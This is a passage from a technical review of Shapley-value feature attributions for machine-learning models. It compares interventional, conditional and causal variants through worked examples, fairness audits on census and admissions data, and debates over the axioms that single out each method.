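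Frye and colleagues also point out that two models can make the same predictions for the whole population and still get different interventional explanations. In the example with two features that always agree, this happens with f = x₁ and f = x₂. The interventional calculation credits x₁ for the first model and x₂ for the second, but only because it uses the models' outputs for the combinations 0, 1 and 1, 0, which never occur. The conditional calculation gives each feature 0.25 for both models. In an experiment with census data, Frye and colleagues retrained an income model to rely less on sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people, but the interventional share of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional share hardly changed.

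### Three experiments from 2020

Chen, Janizek and colleagues used three experiments to support their argument that the choice between interventional and conditional shares depends on whether someone wants to understand a particular model or the part of the world it describes. In their view, interventional shares are "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, while conditional shares are "true to the data" because they spread credit among features that carry the same information.

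One experiment used the mortality model described earlier, where conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index even though the model did not use it. The experiment has no measure of success, but it shows that the disagreement arises in real data. Each side can cite it as evidence against the other.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They imagined applicants who want to lower their predicted risk. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their shares and set up to ten of them to the population average, one at a time, starting with the top-ranked. After each step they recorded the model's log odds of default, a scale on which logistic regression is linear. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

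No other ranking could have beaten the interventional one at any step of this test. In a linear model, setting feature i to its average lowers the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is its interventional share, so ranking features by these shares always makes the largest remaining reduction next. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows from the linear formula.

A small example shows how the conditional ranking does worse. Suppose the model is f = 3x₁ + x₃. It ignores x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The feature x₃ is independent of x₁ and x₂. Every feature has an average of 0, and the applicant's value for each is 1.

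| Feature | Interventional share | Conditional share | Reduction when set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An applicant who changes the two features with the largest interventional shares lowers the output by 4. An applicant who follows the conditional shares wastes the second change on x₂ and lowers the output by 3. The test assumes that people can change one feature without changing the others, which is true of fields on a form but often false of people's finances.

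The third experiment used gene activity measured in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a type of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their shares. The conditional ranking had included more of the 40 causal genes by every position in the list.

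This set-up favours the conditional side, though less completely. The score counts the genes that drive the simulated response, whether or not the model uses them. Lasso tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group, and a causal gene that it drops has an interventional share of zero. The conditional calculation can recover that gene through its correlation with the genes that remain. But its success is not guaranteed, because the same correlations also credit genes that have no effect on the response. The experiment is therefore real evidence, but only about a sparse linear model and a response that is a simple sum.

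Chen and colleagues then replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. With this model, interventional shares identified the causal genes about as well as conditional shares did with Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants to spread credit among correlated genes can therefore change the model instead of computing conditional shares.

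The label "true to the data" is also too strong. A model that gives everyone the same output has conditional shares of zero for every feature, however well those features predict the real outcome. For this reason, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) argue in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* that conditional shares describe the model and the data together. Frye and colleagues showed that the label becomes accurate as a model approaches the best possible one, because its conditional shares then come to reflect how well each feature predicts the outcome. They checked this with a random forest that predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. Its conditional shares, averaged over the data, agreed with those from retraining a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions.

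### How much impossible inputs matter

By the end of 2020, both sides had stated their main arguments. Later work has made the problem of impossible inputs more precise. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, studied a model in which x₁ follows a standard normal distribution and x₂ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 when it is negative. A positive x₁ with x₂ = 0 is therefore impossible, as is a negative x₁ with x₂ = 1.

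Suppose the output is x₁ when x₁ is negative and 2x₁ when it is positive. Several models can reproduce this on all possible inputs but differ on impossible ones. A regression formula extends its straight lines into the impossible regions. A decision tree whose first split is on x₂ returns a constant there, and another tree may never split on x₂. For a person with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, every model predicts −1. The average output is about 0.40, so the shares must add up to −1.40.

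| Model | Interventional share of x₁ | Interventional share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression formula | −1.45 | 0.05 |
| Tree that splits on x₂ first | −0.75 | −0.65 |
| Tree that never splits on x₂ | −1.40 | 0 |

The conditional shares are −0.80 and −0.60 for all three models. The numbers in the table are more useful for seeing how the programs differ internally. But the differences between those numbers are hard to defend when explaining why this person's output is below average, because they come entirely from inputs that cannot occur.

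Real data contain milder versions of the problem. Rozenfeld examined about 680,000 French car insurance records, which include the driver's age and a "bonus-malus" score. The score starts at 100 and can gradually fall to 50 for good drivers. Most drivers over 35 have scores close to 50, while those aged 18 to 23 usually have scores near 100. To explain the prediction for an experienced driver, the interventional calculation inserts a score of 50 into the records of 18-year-olds, a combination for which the model had very little training data.

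Rozenfeld calculated shares for 3,150 drivers, 50 of each age from 18 to 80, then repeated the calculation using only drivers of the same age as reference data. The shares of bonus-malus changed considerably, while those of the remaining features, apart from age, hardly changed. A bonus-malus score near 50 had about the same share at every age with the ordinary reference data, but its share depended strongly on age with the same-age data. Using same-age data effectively makes the calculation conditional on age and leaves it interventional for every other feature. It also removes age from the explanation, because everyone in the comparison has the same age, and Rozenfeld had to make a causal assumption to give age a share again.

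*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* nevertheless rejects conditional shares. Rozenfeld shows that with two features, the conditional share is the average of two causal calculations, one in which x₁ causes x₂ and one in which x₂ causes x₁. The paper concludes that using conditional shares confuses correlation with causation. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Any two-player Shapley value averages over two joining orders, and each order happens to match one of the causal calculations. A conditional expectation can simply be a forecast of the model's output from partial information, which requires no belief about causes. The criticism does apply to people who read a conditional share as the effect of changing a feature.

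### Splitting a share in two

An explanation could report both answers together if both are useful. Michiels and colleagues split each marginal contribution in the conditional game into two parts. Let S be the set of features that have already joined, i the feature joining now, and R the set of features still missing afterwards.

- Model part: E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S] − E[f(X) | x_S]
- Dependence part: E[f(X) | x_S, xᵢ] − E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S]

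The model part is the change in the expected output when the person's value of i goes into the model but expectations about the missing features stay the same. The dependence part is the further change when those expectations are updated to reflect that value. Averaged over all orders, the two parts add up to the feature's conditional share. The model part is always zero for a feature that the model ignores.

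Michiels and colleagues apply this to a model f = x₁ with two yes-or-no features. Each feature is 1 for half the population, and the two agree in 70% of people. In a court, x₁ could be a previous conviction, x₂ race, and the output the predicted risk of reoffending. In a hospital, x₁ could be a high heart rate, x₂ obesity, and the output the risk of a heart attack. For a person with two 1s, the shares again sum to 0.5. The conditional shares are 0.4 for x₁, which comes entirely from the model part, and 0.1 for x₂, which comes entirely from the dependence part.

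According to Michiels and colleagues, the defendant should look at the model part, which shows that the model does not use race. The patient should look at both parts, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk. The advice to the patient depends on a medical fact that is not in the calculation, since the numbers would be the same if obesity and a high heart rate had a common cause and losing weight had no effect on heart rate. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but use correlations because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

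The split doesn't reproduce both sides' answers either. The interventional share of x₁ is 0.5, but its model part is 0.4, because when x₂ joins first, it raises the expected value of x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves only 0.3 for x₁ to add. The model part is a third quantity, and estimating it requires the same conditional distributions that make conditional shares computationally demanding.

Michiels and colleagues also repeated the loan test with a linear model of house prices in Boston, where an imaginary mayor changes features of a town to raise prices. Interventional shares gave the best ranking when changed features were set to their overall averages. But when they were set to the average for towns with the same values on the unchanged features, the model part did. Michiels and colleagues note that both results follow from the formulas. The best method in such a test therefore depends on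 how its designers choose the replacement values.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) makes a similar split for a feature's importance across a whole dataset, where the value function measures how well a coalition predicts the outcome. The marginal contribution of a feature is what it achieves alone, plus any gain from interactions with the features already present, minus the part that depends on overlap with them. A low total can then mean that the feature carries little information, or that it carries a lot that other features also provide. The exact calculation requires a new model for every coalition.

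Another compromise is to follow only dependencies that are certain. *RelShap* (2026) fills in a missing feature from the known ones if they determine it completely, and otherwise draws it from the whole population. Suppose a linear model uses a person's exact age and an age band such as 30–39. The exact age determines the band, but not the reverse. Half of the share that the interventional calculation would give the band therefore goes to exact age instead.

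This avoids estimating conditional distributions but doesn't fully satisfy either side. If the model used only the band, exact age would still receive half the credit, which Janzing and colleagues would reject. When only the band is known, the method draws ages from everyone, so it still creates impossible inputs, such as the band 30–39 with an age of 70.

### What it means for a feature to be irrelevant

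The two camps seem to disagree about when a feature should receive zero attribution. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) trace such disagreements to different definitions of irrelevance. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the model's output. It is marginally irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the outcome, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. It is causally irrelevant if changing it in the world would not affect the outcome.

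An unused feature correlated with a used one can be irrelevant in some of these senses and relevant in others. Take f = x₁ again, and suppose the real outcome is x₁ plus noise. Then x₂ is functionally irrelevant because the model doesn't use it, and conditionally irrelevant because it adds no information beyond x₁. But it is marginally relevant because it helps predict the outcome on its own. The interventional share of x₂ is zero, which matches the functional definition. Its conditional share is not zero, because the Shapley average includes the order in which x₂ joins before x₁. So a conditional share, despite its name, does not show whether a feature adds information beyond the others.

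The dispute has continued into 2026. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls it undesirable for a variable absent from a function to receive importance through its correlations. Gnasso repeats the opposite complaint, that interventional calculations rely on unrealistic inputs and inflate the importance of correlated features. Gnasso also develops statistical inference for the conditional version. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on the properties one wants an explanation to have.

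Sometimes limited access to the model settles the question. An outside auditor may have a table of applicants and their scores but no way to run the model on new inputs. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates shares from such a table alone. According to its appendix, explanations true to the model are unavailable in this situation because they require the model's outputs on new inputs.

For people who use these explanations to make decisions, the choice may matter less than the theoretical debate suggests. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including baseline, interventional and conditional ones, in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether a case was a risk. They saw the model's score, usually with a chart of the shares and a short explanation in words. The layout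 was always the same, and some cases had no explanation, for comparison.

No version made the analysts more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard technical measures of explanation quality also did not predict which explanations people found clear. The participants already had the model's score, so the study cannot show whether a particular version would help an engineer find a fault in the model or an applicant contest a refusal. The results are still a reason for caution about using any version in routine case review, where people who become more confident without becoming more accurate may trust a wrong score.

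## How do assumptions about causes change the shares?

Another answer to the dispute is that missing features should respond to the known ones only where the known features causally affect them. For example, a higher income leads people to spend more, but spending more does not raise their income. A causal graph uses arrows from causes to effects to record these assumptions. The two main ways to use the graph are to change the value function and to restrict the orders in which features join.

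### Setting a trait instead of observing it

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the worth of a coalition as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues apply the same expression to the model's inputs, which gives the interventional value function. Heskes and colleagues apply it to people's real traits, so setting someone's income changes their expected spending if the causal graph has an arrow from income to spending. Causal shares still satisfy all four axioms because only the value function is new.

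Take the earlier example again, with f = x₁, a correlation of 0.8 and a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1. The worth of x₂ alone is now the average of x₁ after somebody sets x₂ to 1. At least three causal stories fit the data:

- x₁ causes x₂, through x₂ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6 × noise. Setting x₂ overrides this equation and does nothing to x₁, so v({2}) = 0.
- A hidden trait z causes both, and each feature equals 0.894z + 0.447 × its own noise. Setting x₂ affects neither z nor x₁, so again v({2}) = 0.
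- x₂ causes x₁, through x₁ = 0.8x₂ + 0.6 × noise. Setting x₂ to 1 raises the average of x₁ to 0.8, so v({2}) = 0.8.

If z and the noise terms are independent and standard normal, all three stories produce the same distribution of x₁ and x₂, so no amount of data on these features could distinguish them. The model is also the same in all three. Yet the causal shares are 1 and 0 in the first two stories and 0.6 and 0.4 in the third.

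Heskes and colleagues also split each share into a direct effect, which comes from putting the feature's value into the model, and an indirect effect, which comes from the resulting change in features that are still missing. When x₂ causes x₁, the 0.6 for x₁ is entirely direct and the 0.4 for x₂ is entirely indirect.

To illustrate the method, Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and assumed that the season affects the weather. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional shares were almost the same on both days, with credit going mainly to temperature. The causal shares differed because the season also received credit, and 13°C is cool for early October but warm for December. Heskes and colleagues find the causal shares more natural, but they did not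 test this on users, and they call for studies that would.

### Letting causes join first

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional value function but averages only over the orders in which known causes join before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information and symmetry requires equal shares, although an analyst may want to credit only the cause.

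If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ must come before x₁ in the order, so x₂ gets 0.8 and x₁ gets 0.2. The table compares the two methods and includes a case where each feature influences the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may do.

| Assumed causal relation | Causal shares of x₁ and x₂ | Asymmetric conditional shares of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| A hidden trait causes both | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
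| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Each influences the other | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Heskes and colleagues criticise the asymmetric result when a hidden cause links the two features. Neither feature comes before the other, so the method averages over both orders and gives x₂ a share of 0.4, even though changing x₂ would affect neither x₁ nor the output. Adding causes first and also using the causal value function fixes this, giving x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of 0.

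When x₂ causes x₁, the causal and asymmetric methods assume the same graph but assign different amounts of credit to the root cause. Heskes and colleagues think the right amount may depend on context, and that crediting the root cause may suit events with a clear order in time.

Asymmetric shares can also jump when an analyst adds an arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent yes-or-no features differ and 0 if they agree, and each feature is "yes" for half the population. For a person whose features differ, the output is 0.5 above average, and each feature gets 0.25 of that difference. Heskes and colleagues add an arrow from x₁ to x₂ with a strength of zero. The asymmetric shares become 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, because x₁ must now be added first and doesn't change the expected output on its own. The causal shares stay at 0.25 each.

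Restricting the orders can make the shares easier to compute. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that, given the graph, exact asymmetric shares sometimes take polynomial time to compute in settings where ordinary SHAP is intractable.

### Does the credit return to a protected attribute?

Now suppose that x₂ is a protected attribute, such as age, and x₁ is an intermediate feature it affects, such as savings. The model uses only savings. Even if everyone agrees that age affects savings, age's share can be 0 (interventional), 0.4 (causal), 0.8 (asymmetric, with causes joining first) or 0 (asymmetric, with effects joining first).

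Frye and colleagues found a similar shift in census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and averaged the shares over people so that the averages divide the model's accuracy among the features. With ordinary conditional shares, sex had a fairly small share. When age, sex, race and native country joined before the other eight features, sex had the largest share, about 3% of the accuracy. Its share rose because sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

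Ordinary SHAP values can credit a feature's indirect effects to the intermediate features. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) used US mortgage data to estimate how race affects refusals. The direct effect was 1.9 percentage points, and another 6.1 points went through intermediate features such as credit scores and debt-to-income ratios. SHAP attributed only 0.8 points to race. The figures need not match, because SHAP divides up a classifier's output while the other figures estimate effects on decisions, but reading the 0.8 points as the whole influence of race would miss most of it.

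Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that two fairness audits of the same function can disagree if they use conditional shares and only one counts an exact copy of a protected attribute as a player. If the copy is an effect of the attribute, causes-first orders give it a share of zero. Kumar and colleagues add that the remaining shares then match those without the copy, but this isn't true if all permitted orders have equal weight. For example, with a feature A, the attribute B and its copy C, the permitted orders are ABC, BAC and BCA, so A joins before B in one order out of three, compared with one out of two when C is absent.

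Whether credit should return to the attribute also depends on which intermediate features are legitimate grounds for a decision. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial university admissions datasets that record gender, department and test score. In both, 80% of women and 20% of men apply to the more competitive department. In the "fair" data, admission depends only on department and test score, and the university admits 62% of men and 38% of women. These figures imply that the competitive department admits 30% of its applicants and the other department admits 70%, regardless of gender. In the "unfair" data, unrecorded referrals also help applicants, and men receive them more often. The university then admits 64% of men and 36% of women.

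Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset and treated department as legitimate, which means it joins before gender. Gender's share then measures what gender adds once department is known. This share vanished in the fair data but not in the unfair data, where gender carries information about the missing referrals. Ordinary shares were non-zero for both models, so they could not distinguish them. The overall admission rates would not have helped much either, because they are so similar.

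The test depends on accepting department as legitimate. If gender joined first, it would receive credit even in the fair data. If the university had deliberately created fewer places in the subjects women prefer, gender's share would still vanish. The method can also understate the influence of intermediate features not accepted as legitimate, because these may join either before or after gender. In the savings example, if savings is not a legitimate ground, averaging over both orders gives age 0.4 instead of 0.8.

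The same question arises in hiring. *PopResume* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that screen résumés, separates job-relevant qualifications from features that act as demographic proxies. It links the qualifications to the legal idea of business necessity and the proxies to redlining, the practice of using something like a neighbourhood to exclude a group. It notes that this interpretation depends on the legal and social context. A causal graph can show that sex affects working hours, but not whether an employer may consider them.

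### Causal context and interventions on arrows

Two proposals from 2026 change the calculation further. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) examines how features relate to the real outcome Y, rather than to a model's output. Its example is a blood glucose test for diabetes, taken by patients who may have eaten breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is typical of both a healthy patient who ate 100 grams and a diabetic patient who ate nothing. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrate are less likely to have diabetes, so ordinary Shapley values give high carbohydrate intake a negative score. A reader could wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

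The mistake comes from observing glucose, which is an effect of both breakfast and diabetes. Martin and Haufe therefore observe only the feature they are scoring and set the others, which they call its causal context:

E[Y | xᵢ, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Setting the glucose reading provides no information about diabetes, so carbohydrate intake gets a score of 0. Glucose keeps its positive score. The causal shares of Heskes and colleagues still make carbohydrate intake negative, because they explain the model's prediction. The negative share is correct for that purpose, since a good model should lower its estimate of diabetes after a large breakfast.

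In 3,000 random linear systems, Martin and Haufe compared a feature's coefficient on its own with its coefficient when a second feature was taken into account. When the second feature was mainly a common effect, like glucose, observing it often changed the first feature's coefficient considerably, but setting it changed almost nothing. In a simulated diabetes dataset, high body mass index had a negative score with ordinary Shapley values and a positive one with the new method. On real measurements of eight proteins, the new scores were closer to each protein's individual association with the target. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because Martin and Haufe argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough. The new scores also don't add up to a fixed total, so they are not shares of a prediction.

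In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) do explain the prediction, and their shares still add up to the total. They object that ordinary causal shares can credit an effect with what it inherited from its cause. When x₂ causes x₁ in the running example, x₁ receives the full 1 whenever it joins first, although 0.8 of that comes from x₂. Adding causes first avoids this, but then a cause never joins after its effect, so it gets no credit for what the two achieve only together.

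DAG-SHAP treats the arrows in the causal graph as the players, including those from features to the model's output. When an arrow joins, it passes on the person's value for the feature at its start. Arrows into a feature must join before arrows out of it, and a feature's share is the sum of the shares of its outgoing arrows. If x₂ causes x₁ in the running example, the arrow from x₂ to x₁ gets a share of 0.8 and the arrow from x₁ to the output gets 0.2, which matches the asymmetric shares.

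The methods differ when features interact. In the model that detects whether two features differ, with the zero-strength arrow from x₁ to x₂, DAG-SHAP gives x₁ a share of 1/6 and x₂ a share of 1/3. The cause, x₁, receives some credit for the interaction, but the arrow still changes the shares, which would be 1/4 each without it. DAG-SHAP therefore reduces the instability that Heskes and colleagues found but does not remove it.

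Sun and colleagues report much smaller errors for DAG-SHAP than for other methods. With a neural network on simulated data, the average error was 6.84 for DAG-SHAP and 19.80 for the next best method, the interventional one. On census data, it was 0.12 for DAG-SHAP and 0.21 for causal shares. However, they built the benchmark by splitting each cause into separate copies, one for each arrow, and applying causes-first orders to the copies, so the benchmark assumes that DAG-SHAP's central idea is right. The results show that DAG-SHAP's estimates are close to what it is designed to calculate, but not that it divides credit better.

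### The graph is seldom known

All these methods need information that the model and its data may not contain. Frye and colleagues call it "exceedingly rare" to know the full causal model behind a machine-learning dataset, which may have hundreds or thousands of features. Their method works with partial knowledge, such as the fact that age precedes education. Kumar and colleagues consider it "a significant limitation" that the shares change with how much of this knowledge is supplied.

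Heskes and colleagues also require only a partial causal order. The user sorts features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the remaining correlations within each group come from hidden causes or mutual influence. The package *shapr* (2025) offers both causal and asymmetric shares on this basis. If all features are in one group, assuming hidden causes reproduces the interventional shares, and assuming mutual influence reproduces the conditional ones.

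Starting from a similar observation, Rozenfeld argues that leaving out the causal graph only replaces explicit causal assumptions with implicit ones, and so welcomes attempts to state those assumptions. Like Rozenfeld's criticism of conditional shares, this argument matters mainly to people who read a share as the effect of changing a trait.

Algorithms can try to learn the graph from data, as *Causal SHAP* (2025) does. In the running example, however, the data can't identify the right graph, because all three causal stories fit equally well. Martin and Haufe recovered the graphs in their test on random systems, but the algorithm they used relies on linear relations and non-normal noise, and they had generated the data with both properties.

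An approximate graph may still be useful where scientists have independent evidence about causes. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) follows changes in the model's output along the arrows of a graph, which takes minutes, while causal Shapley values can take hours. In simulations with a known graph, the method ranked causes about as accurately as causal Shapley values. On real data from interferon-treated cells, with only an approximate graph available, it ranked the proteins that drove the response higher than two methods that use no graph did. Gene regulation is a favourable case because biologists can establish many of the arrows by experiment. A lender can rarely run experiments on how age or sex affects applicants' finances, and it has an interest in which graph the auditor accepts.

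## Do Shapley's axioms make an attribution fair?

In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) write that the four axioms give Shapley explanations "a principled notion of fairness and consistency". But the axioms apply directly to the value function v and only indirectly to the model f.

Most of the axioms have a counterpart for the model f. The dummy axiom becomes the condition that a feature the model ignores gets a share of 0. Additivity becomes linearity, which means that a feature's share for the sum of two models is the sum of its shares for each model. Symmetry becomes the condition that two features get equal shares if the model treats them alike and they have the same values. A method can satisfy every axiom for the value function v and still violate the counterparts for f.

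### Axioms for the game, properties of the model

Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate this with a small population and two features, x and y. Nearly everyone has the values (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and one very rare person has (5, 5). The model f₁ = y² ignores x. Its output for the rare person is 25 and its average is about 2.5, which leaves about 22.5 to divide between the two features.

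Nobody else has x = 5 or y = 5, so either value is enough to identify this person. In the conditional game, v(∅) = 2.5 and v({x}) = v({y}) = v({x, y}) = 25. Whichever feature joins first contributes 22.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 11.25, half the credit, even though the model uses only one of them.

The attributions still satisfy all four axioms. The shares add up to 22.5, and the two features get identical shares because they make identical marginal contributions. The dummy axiom doesn't apply to x, because adding x to the empty coalition raises its worth from 2.5 to 25. In the interventional game, x never changes v, so x gets 0 and y gets 22.5.

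The example of linearity failing is less convincing. Sundararajan and Najmi add a second model, f₂ = x, whose output is 5 for the rare person and 1 on average. They treat f₁ as a model of y alone and f₂ as a model of x alone, so y gets 22.5 from the first and 0 from the second. For the combined model y² + x, the output is 30 and the average is 3.5. Each feature gets half of the 26.5 difference, so y gets 13.25 instead of the 22.5 it gets in total from the separate models.

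This result depends on changing the players between games. If x and y are players in all three games, y gets 11.25 from f₁ and 2 from f₂, which add up to exactly 13.25. In practice, though, an analyst who explains each tree in an ensemble using only that tree's features, then adds up the results, will generally not get the conditional shares of the whole ensemble. Interventional and baseline shares avoid this problem because adding an unused feature as a player leaves the other features' shares unchanged.

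A feature's conditional share can also fall when an increase in the feature raises the output. Suppose the model is f = 100x + y, and the combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. The conditional share of y is 16.1 for a person with (1, 0) and −7.9 for a person with (1, 1), although the higher y raises the output by 1. This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that the person has the 100 points from x. This is sensible for forecasting the output, but it misrepresents what y does in the model. The interventional shares of y are −0.67 and 0.33, which differ by exactly the 1 point that y adds.

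### A uniqueness theorem for the baseline version

Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness theorem whose conditions concern f directly. Besides efficiency and the three counterparts above, it has two further conditions:

- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the shares if the model changes to match.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising a person's value for that feature never lowers its share.

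The baseline version is the only method that meets all six axioms. The proof converts attribution into a cost-sharing problem from economics. A change of units moves the comparison input to zero and makes the person's values non-negative. Linearity then makes it possible to write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. Each function defines a cost-sharing problem, and the economists Friedman and Moulin had already proved uniqueness for such problems.

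The theorem applies only to methods that take a model, a person and one comparison input b, and it gives no guidance on choosing b. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that b should match the applicant on any feature the applicant can't change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only changeable features. Age's share is then 0, however heavily the model penalises it. The proof also assumes that the model's derivatives are bounded, which excludes models with jumps, such as decision trees.

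A different set of conditions can single out a different method. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy the four standard conditions when features are continuous. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only method left is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from b to the person's input. Proportionality requires shares in proportion to the person's values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and b is zero. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ and a person with (5, 1), the output is 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, and each division satisfies its own method's conditions.

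### Equal values with unequal shares

Even when features are independent, averaging over a population can give unequal shares to two features that the model treats alike. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the model is f = x₁ + x₂ and each feature is either 1 or 2. The probability of a 2 is p for x₁ and q for x₂. For a person whose features are both 2, x₁ gets 1 − p and x₂ gets 1 − q. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the shares are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a failure of symmetry.

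Janzing and colleagues reply that the result makes sense because 2 is an ordinary value for x₁ but an unusual one for x₂, and a value farther from its feature's average contributes more to the output's distance from the output's average. They add that nobody would say a feature exactly at its average helped to move the output away from the output's average. They also note that the axiom holds because the game is not symmetric, with x₁ alone worth 3.1 and x₂ alone worth 3.9.

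Janzing and colleagues have the better argument here. Sundararajan and Najmi's own symmetry condition for the baseline version requires equal shares only if the two features also have equal comparison values. The natural equivalent for a population is that the two features have the same distribution, and in this example they don't. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that symmetry needs this condition when the comparison input is random.

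### Is additivity a reasonable demand?

Datta and colleagues object to additivity because it implies that multiplying the explained quantity by a constant multiplies every feature's influence by the same constant, which they find hard to justify. The objection is weak because efficiency already requires the total to scale by that constant, and an analyst who switches from probabilities to percentages would expect every share to become 100 times as large.

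Datta and colleagues prefer to replace additivity and the dummy axiom with Peyton Young's strong monotonicity axiom. It applies to any two games, v and w, with the same players. If player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w, then i's share must be at least as large in v. They give the example of a person who receives reports on two loan applications. If gender had a consistently greater effect on one application, the report on that application should show a greater influence for gender.

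Monotonicity, together with efficiency and symmetry, implies the dummy axiom. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, efficiency and symmetry give every player 0. A dummy player in any other game makes the same marginal contributions as in that game, so monotonicity requires the same share, 0. Only the Shapley value satisfies Young's axioms, and it is additive, so anyone who accepts them must also accept additivity. Young's theorem gives a more natural justification for the same shares than Shapley's axioms do.

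Symmetry is still necessary. Lundberg and Lee argued that their three conditions, which resemble Young's without symmetry, were enough to determine the Shapley values, but Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. Suppose the model is x₁x₂x₃, each feature is almost always 0, and all three are 1 for a particular person. The Shapley values give each feature about 1/3 of the credit. A rule that always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ also meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions, but it gives nearly all the credit to x₃.

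Young's axiom doesn't carry over from v to f either. Suppose x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and is independent of y. Changing the model from √x + y to x + y makes the output more sensitive to x everywhere in this range. Yet for a person with x = 2, the share of x falls from 0.032 to 0, because √2 is slightly above the average of √x, while 2 is the average of x. The share measures the effect of having this person's value instead of others in the population, and a more sensitive model can reduce that effect.

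Additivity also limits explanations of models that predict several things at once, such as a patient's age and metabolic risk. An analyst might want one explanation that reflects how the outputs are related. Biccari and colleagues prove that if the four axioms hold for lists of numbers as they do for single numbers, each output must have its own separate Shapley calculation. The original uniqueness proof also works when a coalition's worth is a list. Biccari and colleagues note that a joint explanation is possible only if it gives up at least one axiom.

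### What an average can explain

Kumar and colleagues think additivity suits some models much better than others. They describe an alternative rule that gives dummy features nothing and divides the total equally among the rest, which satisfies all the other axioms. Suppose a linear model is f = 3x₁ + x₂, the features are independent with averages of 0, and a person has the value 1 for both. The alternative rule gives each feature 2, while the Shapley shares are 3 and 1, which reflect the coefficients because of additivity.

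When a model multiplies its features, the Shapley value can be as uninformative as the equal split. Suppose f = x₁x₂, the features are independent with mean 0, and a person has x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, so the output is 1. Every coalition except the full one is worth 0, so each feature gets 0.5, as it would for any other pair of values with the same product. These shares don't reflect that raising x₁ by 1 adds only 0.1 to the output, while raising x₂ by 1 adds 10. Equal shares are defensible in one respect, because setting either feature to its average reduces the output to 0.

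A large positive share also doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues use the model f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets 2, so the only feature has a share of 2. But the output is highest at x = 1, so any change to x would lower it. The share is calculated correctly, but an applicant looking for advice would probably misread it as a reason to raise x.

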